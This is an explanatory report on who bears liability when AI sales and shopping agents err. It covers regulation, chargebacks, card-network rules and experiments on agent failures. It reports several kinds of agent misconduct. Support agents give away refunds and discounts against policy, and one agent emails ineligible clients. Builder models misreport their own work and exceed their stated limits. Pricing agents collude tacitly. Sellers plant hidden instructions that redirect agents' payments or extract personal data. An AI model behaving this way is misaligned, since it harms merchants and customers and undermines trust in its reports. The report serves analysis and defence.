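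Neither theory would be much help to a shop with a faulty coupon tool. One shop's loss isn't a public nuisance. The deception theory could matter more if a model provider publicly promised more reliability than its own tests showed, because app developers and merchants rely on such promises when they choose a model.

### British rules for an agent that someone else supplied

British law holds the merchant responsible first. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans unfair commercial practices, such as misleading customers or leaving out information they need. It also lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide that a business has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that these powers apply to an AI agent's conduct just as they do to a person's.

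In March 2026 the CMA published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which compares an AI agent to an employee. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for what the agent does "even if someone else designed or provides" it. The business must also check that the supplier has taken appropriate steps to make the agent comply with consumer law, and may break the law if it fails to check. The CMA suggests that businesses use the guidance in discussions with their suppliers.

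The CMA expects businesses to test an agent before using it, have a suitable person regularly review its conversations and fix problems quickly. For example, if an agent repeatedly fails to account for a shop's extended returns policy, the business should promptly refine the agent's prompts and workflows. This advice is reasonable for a company that controls its own chatbot, but a merchant that rents a standard app can often only adjust a few settings, complain to the developer or switch the app off.

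The guidance gives the maximum fine as 10% of worldwide turnover, but the Act allows up to £300,000 if that is greater, so the limit for a small shop is higher than 10%. A shop that sells £500,000 of goods a year could in theory be fined £300,000. The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets a lower maximum for small firms. A fine that large would be far out of proportion to a chatbot's mistake and is very unlikely. The CMA can also order the shop to compensate customers, and the amount for a wrong refund promise would usually be small.

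The CMA may also be able to pursue businesses other than the merchant. CMS's *AI shopping agents* notes that the Act defines a commercial practice as anything a trader does or fails to do in promoting or supplying products to consumers. CMS thinks this is wide enough to cover companies that provide shopping agents to consumers. On the same reading, it could cover the developer of a shop's sales assistant. If one app gave false cancellation rights in 500 shops, it would make far more sense to bring one case against the developer than 500 against the merchants.

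A merchant also has a defence to the Act's main criminal offences if it took all reasonable precautions and broke the rules because of someone else's act or default. Records of the questions it asked the developer and the tests it ran would help prove this defence. But the CMA can fine a merchant without showing that the merchant was careless.

In November 2025 the CMA opened its first investigations under the new powers, into eight businesses including the ticket sellers StubHub and viagogo and the furniture retailer Wayfair. The investigations concerned practices such as hidden fees and misleading countdown timers, and none was about AI. Most of the CMA's contact with traders never becomes a case. For example, it also sent advisory letters to 100 other businesses.

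### The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law already bans misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not a business uses AI. The European Commission plans to add a Digital Fairness Act, with a proposal scheduled in its work programme for the last quarter of 2026. Its 2025 consultation on the act covered manipulative design, addictive features, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The plan creates no duties for merchants yet, because Parliament and the member states must first agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year after the proposal.

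For shops, the most important choice in the new law will be whom it binds. EU consumer law mostly places duties on the trader that sells to the consumer. If the Commission simply adds rules on manipulative chatbots to that model, merchants will be responsible for sales tactics that app developers built in. Placing a duty on developers as well would give them some of the responsibility for what they design. The amended AI Act offers a precedent, since its ban on AI systems that create intimate images without consent gives developers and users separate duties.

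### AI decisions and false advertising

The ten cases described here at length become fourteen when the other four from Operation AI Comply join them. (This treats the many RealPage lawsuits as one case.)

| What the case is mainly about | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A decision, recommendation or price produced with AI | Rite Aid, Earnest, Instacart, SafeRent, RealPage | 5 |
| False advertising of an AI product or business scheme | Air AI, DoNotPay, three online-store schemes | 5 |
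| A model provider's warnings, safety claims or testing | DeepSeek, OpenAI | 2 |
| Something else | Rytr (fake reviews that users might publish), Amazon (no AI) | 2 |

The cases here split evenly between decisions and advertising partly because of how they were selected. A full count would include a larger share of advertising cases, since the FTC has brought others over false claims about AI. In 2025, for example, accessiBe agreed to pay the FTC $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people. Advertising cases are easier to prove because a regulator can compare the advertisement with the product. To prove that a credit model discriminates, a regulator needs the model's data and someone who can analyse them.

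The five cases about decisions also give limited guidance. SafeRent was a private suit, and the inquiries into Instacart have produced no finding about its price tests. Rite Aid and Earnest settled, as did RealPage with the federal government. None of the five involved a shop's chatbot. No model provider was held responsible in any of the fourteen cases for what another company's app told a customer.

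Most of the defendants had to answer for something they did or failed to do themselves. Rite Aid failed to check its vendors' technology, Air AI allegedly lied about its product, and RealPage designed the system that pooled the landlords' data. Amazon is the main exception, because other companies made and sold the dangerous goods. The FTC first treated Rytr as another exception but later reversed its position.

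### Are small merchants the usual targets?

None of the fourteen defendants or groups of defendants in these cases was a small shop that had installed somebody else's AI. The cases therefore don't support a common assumption among people who worry about AI liability, that authorities will go after small merchants because they are the easiest businesses to find. The businesses that used AI were a national pharmacy chain, a lender and, in the tenants' case against RealPage, about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in the country. Some of the vendors were small companies, but an FTC case against a small vendor can protect thousands of customers at once. Small merchants, or people hoping to become merchants, appear mainly as victims, in the Air AI case and the three online-store schemes.

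Published cases are a biased sample, however, because authorities announce their big cases and settle many small ones with a letter or a visit from a local official. In Germany, competitors and consumer associations do much of the enforcement, and small businesses are easy targets for warning letters and court orders. For example, a consumer association won its case against the cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify over its chatbot's boastful claims without a regulator's help.

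Small merchants are also legally exposed. The CMA would hold a shop responsible for a chatbot it rents, and the FTC's case against Rite Aid shows that an authority may punish the company using a system but not the vendors. A merchant's best protection at present is probably that its mistakes are too small to interest a national regulator, but that doesn't help if the app makes the same mistake in a thousand other shops.

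## Who pays when the buyer's own AI agent gets the purchase wrong?

In the disputes described so far, a business was using the AI. Customers now have their own AI agents, which compare products, fill a basket and pay. The merchant didn't choose the agent and may not know that one placed the order, but can still end up paying for the agent's mistake, mainly because of how card payments work.

### Four ways to buy the wrong filter

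Suppose a woman in Ohio needs a new water filter for her coffee machine. She has an AI agent that can pay with her card, and the company that runs the agent is its operator. The agent could fail her in four ways:

- It has no authority to buy. She asked it only to compare prices, and it ordered a filter.
- It exceeds its authority. She set a limit of $50, and it spent $75.
- It misreads her instructions but stays within the limit. It spent $48 on a filter for a different machine.
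- A seller deceives it. The shop's page falsely stated that the filter fits her machine, or contained hidden text telling AI agents to choose it.

If the agent had no authority to buy or exceeded it, the buyer can dispute whether she authorised the payment. If it misunderstood her instructions, she did authorise the payment, and payment law hardly addresses the poor result. A seller that lies on its product page is in the wrong whether a person or a program reads the lie. Text hidden on the page is a newer problem, because a court would have to decide whether words that no human sees can mislead a consumer.

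### One disputed payment of $48

Take the agent that misread her. It bought the $48 filter from a small online shop, which had paid $30 for it and sent exactly what the agent ordered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* describes how banks can pass such a loss along until it reaches the merchant. A chargeback typically works like this:

1. The customer complains to the bank that issued her card. She may claim that she never authorised the payment or that the goods were wrong.
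2. The issuing bank credits her account and gives the claim a code, such as fraud or goods not as described.
3. The card network passes the claim to the shop's bank and moves the $48 back to the issuing bank.
4. The shop's bank takes the $48 from the shop and usually adds a fee, say $15.
5. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence back through the banks. If they still disagree, the network can decide, for a fee far above $48.

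If the customer wins the dispute and keeps the filter, the shop loses $30 of stock and the $15 fee, and receives no payment. It could still sue her for the price, because a chargeback doesn't settle who was right under the contract, but few shops would sue over $48.

A shop normally answers a fraud claim with evidence that the cardholder placed the order, such as her device, her IP address and the pages she viewed. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) says that when an agent places the order, this evidence often leads to the agent operator's servers. (Chargeflow sells chargeback services, so it benefits when merchants worry about this.) A merchant can move the fraud loss to the bank that issued the card by using 3-D Secure, a check in which the bank asks the cardholder to confirm the payment, but agents often can't complete it.

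The shop may lose a claim it ought to win. If the customer gave her agent the card, the payment was probably authorised. But only she and the agent's operator know what she told the agent, and the shop may have no evidence except a card number and a delivery receipt.

The shop has a better defence if she complains that the filter was wrong. It can show that its page listed the compatible machines and that it delivered what the order specified. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) warns that customers who simply dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to call it a delivery failure. Even with good evidence, an owner may decide that $48 isn't worth an hour's work.

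Goodwin adds that a merchant with too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its card processing. Chargeflow says Visa's own monitoring programme applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month in the United States, so it is unlikely to catch a small shop. The shop's payment processor may act at a lower number. Chargeflow knows of no public figure for how often customers dispute purchases made by agents.

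### Did she authorise the payment?

American law treats credit and debit cards differently. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a payment is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, protects customers less. As Goodwin reads it, a customer who gives an agent her payment credentials has authorised its payments, even if it goes beyond her instructions, until she tells the bank she has withdrawn permission. If a payment is unauthorised, her liability is typically limited to $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, provided she reports it in time.

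On this reading, the $48 filter is an authorised purchase on either card. The $75 filter is very likely authorised on a debit card, and arguably on a credit card. The customer who asked only for a price comparison has the strongest case that her purchase was unauthorised, because letting software compare prices isn't the same as letting it pay. But if she had already stored her card with the agent, the bank would argue that she had given it the means to pay.

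Goodwin considers the division of responsibility between customers and their banks largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), the banks' own trade association, is less confident. In a paper on payments made by AI agents, it describes existing consumer protection rules, including the 1978 law behind Regulation E, as having "an uncertain application" to such payments. That doubt seems justified, because Congress was thinking of people who lend someone a card, which is rather different from giving an agent a digital token that works for one purchase.

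Regulation Z also lets credit card customers dispute goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Regulation E has no equivalent, so a debit card customer with the wrong filter has to rely on the card network's chargeback rules. In either case, the shop can reply that it delivered what the agent agreed to buy.

A small merchant can also be the buyer. If its AI agent orders the wrong stock and pays the supplier by bank transfer, these consumer rules don't apply. Under the commercial code that every state has adopted, the bank and the merchant can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the merchant even if nobody there authorised it.

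### What the card networks changed in 2026

Visa has gone furthest in writing rules for agents. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, dates the first express provisions for them in Visa's public rulebook to April 2026 and explains why the older payment categories suit agents poorly. When a cardholder starts a payment, the network expects a person to take part at that moment. When a merchant starts one, such as a monthly subscription charge, that payment must be linked to an earlier one. If an agent finds an unfamiliar shop and pays while its user is asleep, the payment fits neither category.

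According to Chargeflow, the 24 October 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any action of a registered agent provider, as if she had made the payment herself. The provider must check her identity and consent, buy only within the criteria she set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Read literally, the rule makes her responsible even for a $75 purchase that the provider had no right to make.

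Visa's new rule should help a shop that can show its order came from a registered agent. But Visa created no dispute procedure for agents' purchases and did not tell banks how much weight to give the rule. A network's rule also can't take away a cardholder's rights under Regulation Z. According to Chargeflow, the issuing bank typically bears fraud losses when a registered agent pays with a token through a network's own programme. That doesn't help the shop when a buyer complains about receiving the wrong filter, because nobody committed fraud.

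American Express has promised in *The next generation of commerce* to protect eligible customers "in the future" from charges caused by an agent's error. The customer must have authorised a registered agent, and the agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent. American Express issues many of its own cards, so it can make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard, which would need thousands of banks to agree. The announcement doesn't mention merchants, so American Express might still recover the money from the shop.

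Mastercard has not taken a position on who should pay when a buyer's AI agent gets a purchase wrong. Its *Agentic commerce standards* includes the example of an agent that buys the wrong underwear, and raises the question of whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the customer should pay. Mastercard answers that it and its partners, including AI companies, are still building the standards.

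### What a signed record can prove

Payment protocols are shared technical rules that let agents, shops and payment companies exchange orders and permissions. The three best known leave different evidence:

| Protocol | Who built it | What its records can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | The order and the payment token that the agent sent to the shop | Whether the customer wanted that item |
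| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, now with the FIDO Alliance | The instructions and purchase that the customer approved, with a digital signature | Whether the agent understood the instructions |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, with Cloudflare | That a recognised agent meant to look at or buy a product, and whether the shop may know the customer | Whether the purchase matched her wishes |

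AP2 keeps the most useful record for this kind of dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that an "intent mandate" records what the customer told the agent to do, and a "cart mandate" confirms the particular purchase. The customer may approve the cart herself, or the agent may complete the purchase within limits she set earlier. Her own approval is much better evidence because it shows she had the chance to see the item.

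Suppose a customer signed an instruction to buy "a coffee machine filter, up to $50", and the agent bought one for $48 that doesn't fit. The record proves that the price was within her limit, but it can't show that the agent chose the wrong filter, because she never named her machine. If she had named the model, the record would show the agent's mistake, which would help her against the operator.

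A detailed record could also hurt the shop. If the shop's software receives an instruction naming one machine and sells a filter for another, the customer can argue that the shop had reason to know of the mistake. In a similar example from Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who has a conference in Paris, Texas, and leaves the French hotel a note about the Texas conference. A small shop that can't make its software read such instructions may be better off not receiving them.

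Records of agents' purchases don't yet fit the dispute system well. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* finds no code for these purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides, and no field in a dispute file for the contents of a mandate. Massar, in *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, reports a complaint that the protocols are "dangerously low on commercial terms". The protocols can document a mistake in detail without settling who pays for it. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant remains the seller of record and handles refunds and chargebacks.

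### The argument over AI wallets

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched a digital wallet that lets its agents pay. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but the wallet is initially open only to Pro subscribers in the United States. The customer sees the items, the total and the card, and approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) notes that this creates a record of what the customer authorised.

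The approval screen should stop most purchases that exceed an agent's authority, but it will be worse at catching misunderstandings. A customer who sees "water filter, $48" may well approve it without checking the model number, and the record of her approval then counts against her. According to Chargeflow, OpenAI's terms state that OpenAI is not the merchant and does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

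*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control, rather than asking for approval every time. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026), a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and AI company founder, welcomes this because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". Wagman imagines an agent planning a family holiday for $5,000. It books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Neither a fraud claim nor a complaint about delivery would apply, because the family authorised every payment and every seller delivered.

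Wagman wants the industry to agree in advance on who pays, and wants mandates to record priorities and conditions, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have prevented the worst of the flight problem. The lost bags would have been harder to prevent, because no customer can list everything a seller's agent might try to remove.

At a banking conference the same month, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports. The panel also discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised.

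The European Commission has formally proposed the Digital Fairness Act. According to Chargeflow, the text of 11 November 2026 would let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract an agent makes, only those within set limits, or none. When sellers pay an agent's operator, the operator would have to disclose the payment and get the customer's confirmation. The proposal would not determine who bears a chargeback.

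### Target's terms

Some retailers have set their own rules without waiting for the networks. Under Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), updated on 22 March, purchases by an AI agent the customer has authorised are "considered transactions authorized by you". The customer must review what the agent does and promptly report anything outside its permissions. The duty to review was still in the version ConductAtlas captured on 8 August (*User Must Monitor Agent Activity*, 2026).

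Target's changed terms cover third-party agents that both the customer and Target have approved, and they ban all others. TechSpot instead presented the change as covering Target's own shopping assistant, built on Google's Gemini model. The consequences are milder than the wording suggests, because a Target spokesperson said customers could return goods bought through Gemini under the normal policy. A return resolves most cases of a wrong filter.

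The terms are inconsistent about an agent that exceeds its authority. One sentence treats an agent's actions as the customer's if they are "within the scope of your approved permissions". Another covers purchases by an authorised agent without mentioning scope. If a customer had approved a limit of $50 and the agent spent $75, she would rely on the first of these. American courts often read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them.

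Target's terms can't remove the customer's rights against her bank, because the bank is not a party to them. The terms may still be evidence against her, since a customer who expressly lets an agent place orders will struggle to argue that it had no authority. Target doesn't claim more than this, and promises to judge disputes by the permissions in force, the evidence and applicable law.

A European retailer would gain less from copying the clause. Under EU payment law, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank, and a shop's terms can't change what counts as consent. The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. If she didn't authorise the payment, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She bears at most €50 of the loss unless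 she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

Many online payments in the EU also require the customer to approve a specific amount and seller. That is difficult if she wants her agent to choose the seller later, though agents were already completing live purchases at European merchants by July (Visa, 2026). If she agreed to a card payment without an exact amount, she normally has eight weeks to reclaim an amount she could not reasonably have expected. This might help with the $75 filter but not with the $48 one.

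An EU customer has a simpler remedy for the $48 filter, because consumer law lets her cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. She may have to pay the return postage. The shop gets the filter back, which it often would not after a chargeback. This right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for fixed dates, so it would not help Wagman's family.

### The error rule in section 10

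American customers have no general right to cancel an online purchase, but section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act may let them undo a mistake. Section 14, which lets a shop's software form a contract with a customer, also lets two programs form one without a person involved. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that shopping agents can probably bind their users, but that users can get out of the contract if they weren't given a chance to prevent or correct an error. Stern and Greenwood read section 10 the same way and would apply it to an agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. Both sources say that a contract can't remove this right, so Target's terms couldn't either.

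Section 10 is narrower than these readings suggest. It protects an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". This clearly covers a customer who types 100 instead of 1 at a shop's checkout. In the filter case, the buyer's own agent made the error. She could argue that the agent is another person's because it belongs to the operator, but her money went to the shop. She could instead argue that her agent's errors count as her own. The shop would then point to the review page at its checkout, which offered a chance to correct the order even if the agent clicked through it.

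To use the rule, she must also tell the other side promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. An approval screen like OpenAI's would usually defeat the claim, because it gives her the chance that section 10 requires. Operators therefore have a legal reason to keep asking for approval even when customers would rather not be asked. If section 10 doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does, but it rarely helps against a shop that had no reason to suspect a mistake.

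### Customer, operator, merchant or network

The case for making the customer pay for the error is that she chose the agent, wrote the instruction and gets the convenience. She is also the only one who knows what she wanted, and a shop should not have to pay because she changed her mind. But she can't inspect the agent, and no instruction covers everything. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight meeting all of a traveller's stated conditions, but with a one-hour connection in which to clear customs and recheck bags, which few people would think to forbid. Customers who had to pay for such errors might also stop letting agents shop for them. In a survey in Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, but 95% had at least one concern.

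The operator decides how its agent interprets instructions and when the agent asks for confirmation, and it sees errors across all its customers. Its responsibility is clearest when the agent breaks a fixed limit, such as by spending $75 when the limit is $50, because ordinary software can easily check this. It is less clear when the buyer's instruction was vague or the seller lied. OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases at launch, so it would have to cover losses from other income, such as subscriptions. An operator that uses another company's model may not recover much from that company, given model providers' usual contract terms.

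A merchant that deceives an agent or sends the wrong goods should pay. In other cases, the main argument for charging the merchant is convenience, because the chargeback system can already recover money from it. A merchant that refused agents' orders would lose sales, and Worldpay notes that tools built to block bots can't yet identify the ones shopping for real customers. According to Goodwin, large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk to the agent's operator, but smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

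The card networks could spread occasional losses over a huge number of payments and refuse to register careless operators. They have also changed behaviour before by reallocating losses. Wagman recalls that when chip cards arrived, the networks shifted certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever party had not adopted the technology, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade. Under a similar rule, an operator that sends no signed instruction, or a bank that ignores one, could bear the loss. If the networks paid for agents' mistakes themselves, they would probably recover the cost through card fees, and even a shop that had never sold to an agent would pay part of it.

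## Who could have prevented the failures seen so far, and can it be proved?

People arguing over who should pay for an AI agent's mistake usually assume that somebody could have prevented it. Researchers can test this by changing the model, the instructions or the tools and seeing whether the mistake goes away. Experiments so far suggest that app developers could stop many wrong discounts and refunds with ordinary code, but that some biases in how agents shop persist even when the agents are told to ignore them. Proving who was at fault in a particular case is much harder, because several companies hold the records.

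### Refunds and discounts against the rules

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test for shops. A coding agent, the "builder", read a fictional company's documents and staff chats and used them to write a customer support agent, much as an app developer would. The support agent then dealt with simulated customers. The researchers tested seven models as the builder, but every support agent ran on the same model, 5.6 Sol. They graded 15,571 conversations by the actions the support agent took, such as issuing a credit.

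One customer of a fictional airline sent a message disguised as a system override that ordered the agent to issue a $500 travel credit. No agent paid, even where the builder had left out the airline's rule against such messages, so the resistance probably came from the model's training. But when customers who didn't qualify politely asked the agent to skip the usual steps or make an exception for family, about nine in ten agents paid, even when they had the relevant rule in their files.

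Most of the few agents that refused were designed to work through a list of conditions before paying. All the agents ran on the same model, so this is good evidence that the app's design matters. It isn't proof, because the researchers ran each design only once and didn't test whether adding a checklist would improve a failing agent.

Merchants can also cause failures by leaving gaps in their policies. In another test, the researchers deleted the clause assigning a certain kind of request to a team. Agents from six of the seven builders then failed every ticket of that kind, sending customers to a team that appeared only in a retired note. A shop that never writes down whether sale items are returnable leaves the same kind of gap. The merchant could fill it, but the developer could also make the app pass such questions to a person.

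Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) suggests the same with real goods, though with much less control over the conditions. In its first phase, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked the model into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. After one employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the model announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that the model gave in because it had been trained to be helpful, but also thought that better instructions and tools would fix much of the problem.

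For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the AI shopkeeper what each item had cost and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes, but it changed the model, instructions and tools together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

It also added an AI manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses, so a developer that uses a second copy of a model to approve coupons may get less protection than it expects. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that when the *Wall Street Journal* tried the improved system in its own office, the shop lost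 over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, did more to separate instructions from hard limits, although the simulated business was a small Hong Kong asset manager rather than a shop. An agent had to email updates to eligible clients while a manager sent six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients. When the system prompt spelled out who was eligible, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt described the job only vaguely, it did so in 13 of 15. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the clear prompt, but that was the result with three messages.)

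Voroshilov then kept the vague prompt and added a check that blocked any email to an ineligible person. No such email got through in 15 runs, though the agent tried between 2 and 12 times in each. The check had a drawback, because in two runs the agent ended up emailing nobody. Voroshilov concludes that clear instructions, a restricted search tool or the check would each be enough on its own. The results support this only for the check, because clear instructions failed in 4 of 15 runs and no run used the restricted tool by itself. The main experiments also used a single model, and Voroshilov has a commercial interest in AI governance advice.

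A maximum discount in the coupon tool is the same kind of control as that check. Code that rejects any discount above 15% would have stopped the 80% coupon, whether the cause was a model update, a vague instruction or a customer's flattery. The developer could write that code, and the merchant could choose the figure if the app had a setting for it. Shopify could also set a limit, since its systems create the coupon. None of these experiments tested a platform limit, but a limit worked in practice when the small British shop's checkout rejected the 80% code that its chatbot had invented.

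### The first offer and the top row

When a buyer uses an agent, the loss may fall on the buyer or on a seller whose better product the agent ignores. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors and dealt with the businesses' agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Every model tested chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time and, in most cases, almost never chose the third. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its price.

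The bias appeared in models from several companies, which makes training a likely source. A platform might still be able to prevent the harm without changing any model, by holding offers for a minute and then delivering them together. The researchers did not test this, but they did find that the stronger models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses listed together in search results, which makes it plausible.

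That result does not hold everywhere. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that position had large effects on models of about the same generation. They showed shopping agents mock web pages with eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels across 500 pages for each of eight types of product. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row but preferred different columns.

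The researchers fitted a standard model of choice, in which each feature multiplies the odds that the agent picks a product. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for the top row was 1.224, so moving to the top row multiplied the odds by e^1.224, or about 3.4. The coefficient for the logarithm of price was −1.623. A seller that moved to the top row could therefore charge about 2.1 times as much (e^(1.224/1.623)) and have the same chance of a sale.

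Allouah and colleagues found that telling the agent to ignore position, an app developer's obvious remedy, made no significant difference to the position bias of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias also remained when the agents received a plain list of data instead of a web page. These are 2025 models, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still reports a strong bias towards options that come first.

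A developer could instead run the same choice several times with the products in a different order and take the most frequent answer. A platform could shuffle the list for each agent, which would stop the bias from always favouring the same seller but wouldn't remove it. Both ideas are inferences from the results. The first requires more computing, and the second reduces advertising income.

### Fake awards and hidden instructions

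Some sellers will try to exploit shopping agents. Bansal and colleagues gave businesses descriptions with invented awards, made-up reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or text disguised as a system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and when given the fake instructions they often sent all their payments to the dishonest business. The market and its rules were the same each time, so the difference came from the model. The model provider isn't solely responsible, though, because somebody else chose which model to use.

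Later models still have this weakness. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models that bargained on a user's behalf. Instructions planted in the other side's messages raised the rate of breaches, such as disclosing private data, by 16 percentage points. False urgency and claims of authority had no significant effect. In one exchange, a small model sent its user's home address and passport number in reply to a fake compliance check. Better training might have prevented this, and the model could not have sent the passport number if the app had never given it access.

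These results are almost the reverse of those for support agents, which ignored the fake override and gave in to polite requests. The models and tasks differed, so the two findings don't conflict. But a developer can't assume a model that resists one trick will resist another.

### Prices that rise together

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than competition would normally allow, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Small, innocent-looking changes to the instructions substantially affected how high prices went.

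The experiment is therefore evidence that a developer's instructions can make the problem better or worse, but it also suggests that a developer might not recognise a harmful instruction by reading it. To find one, the developer would have to simulate several shops using the app at once. A merchant would have almost no chance of noticing the problem, because it sees little more than its own prices. A platform that hosts many of the competing shops could look for prices that move together, though the experiment did not test this. RealPage's rent software is an easier case, because the company could have stopped pooling competitors' private data.

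### Why a fault is hard to trace

The person who loses money may not notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In two of the four markets, each person was randomly assigned either the larger Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Despite the price gap, people rated the deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. A merchant whose app switches to a cheaper model might therefore lose a little on every sale and never complain.

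Even after someone notices an error, the developer may not be able to reproduce it, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. With the vague prompt, Voroshilov's agent emailed anywhere from 0 to 220 people under the same conditions. If a coupon app gives a ruinous discount in one of every 1,000 conversations like the customer's, a developer that replays the conversation 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the error. It needs about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance. Passing tests are therefore weak evidence that the app works unless the developer also says how many tests it ran.

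The model may also have changed in the meantime. While Allouah and colleagues were working, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. A slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row, and one fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points. Between August and September 2025, the official release's preference for the top row grew significantly, though the model's name stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change over those weeks. A log that records only a model's name may therefore not identify which version answered the customer.

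Asking the AI to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, since its account may be plausible but untrue, as Reed and colleagues warn. The developer's description of the app may also be wrong. Devanathan and colleagues found that two of their builder models kept listing instruction files that never reached the support agent, and three exceeded their own stated limits on calls to the model. An investigator therefore needs a record of what the app sent, not just its documentation.

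### Can software find the fault?

Researchers have tried to automate the task of identifying which agent caused a failure in systems where several AI agents work together. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of logs of failed tasks from 127 such systems. In each log, human experts marked the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Later that year, West and colleagues reported finding the right step in 47% of the benchmark's automatically generated cases and 29% of its harder, hand-built ones. Even these better results would be far too unreliable to decide who should pay for an error.

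Devanathan and colleagues used a narrower and more dependable method. If the support agent lacked the rule it needed, they blamed the builder. If it had the rule and still failed, they usually blamed the agent. A language model searched the agent's files for the rule and had to quote it word for word. A program rejected any quotation that wasn't in the files. Support agents received more of the blame than builders in all three benchmark settings.

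This doesn't mean that model providers are legally at fault for most failures. When an agent had the refund rule and paid anyway, the researchers attributed the failure to the agent. But they point out that the builders had given the agents refund tools with no safeguards, and a court asking who could have prevented the payment might well choose the developer. The researchers also knew the correct policy and could read every file and conversation, while nobody in a real chain of suppliers has all that information.

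### The records that would settle the coupon case

Six kinds of record would probably show who caused the 80% coupon. We can infer who likely holds each one from where each part of the system runs, though practices vary between companies.

| Record | Who probably holds it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Model provider, and the developer if its app logs the version | Whether the error followed an update |
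| App instructions at the time | App developer | Whether the instructions on discounts were vague |
| Tool permissions and limits | Platform for the permission, developer for the tool's code | Whether anything limited the size of a discount |
| Full conversation, including the request to the coupon tool | App developer, while the merchant may have only the chat | What the customer said, and where the figure 80 first appeared |
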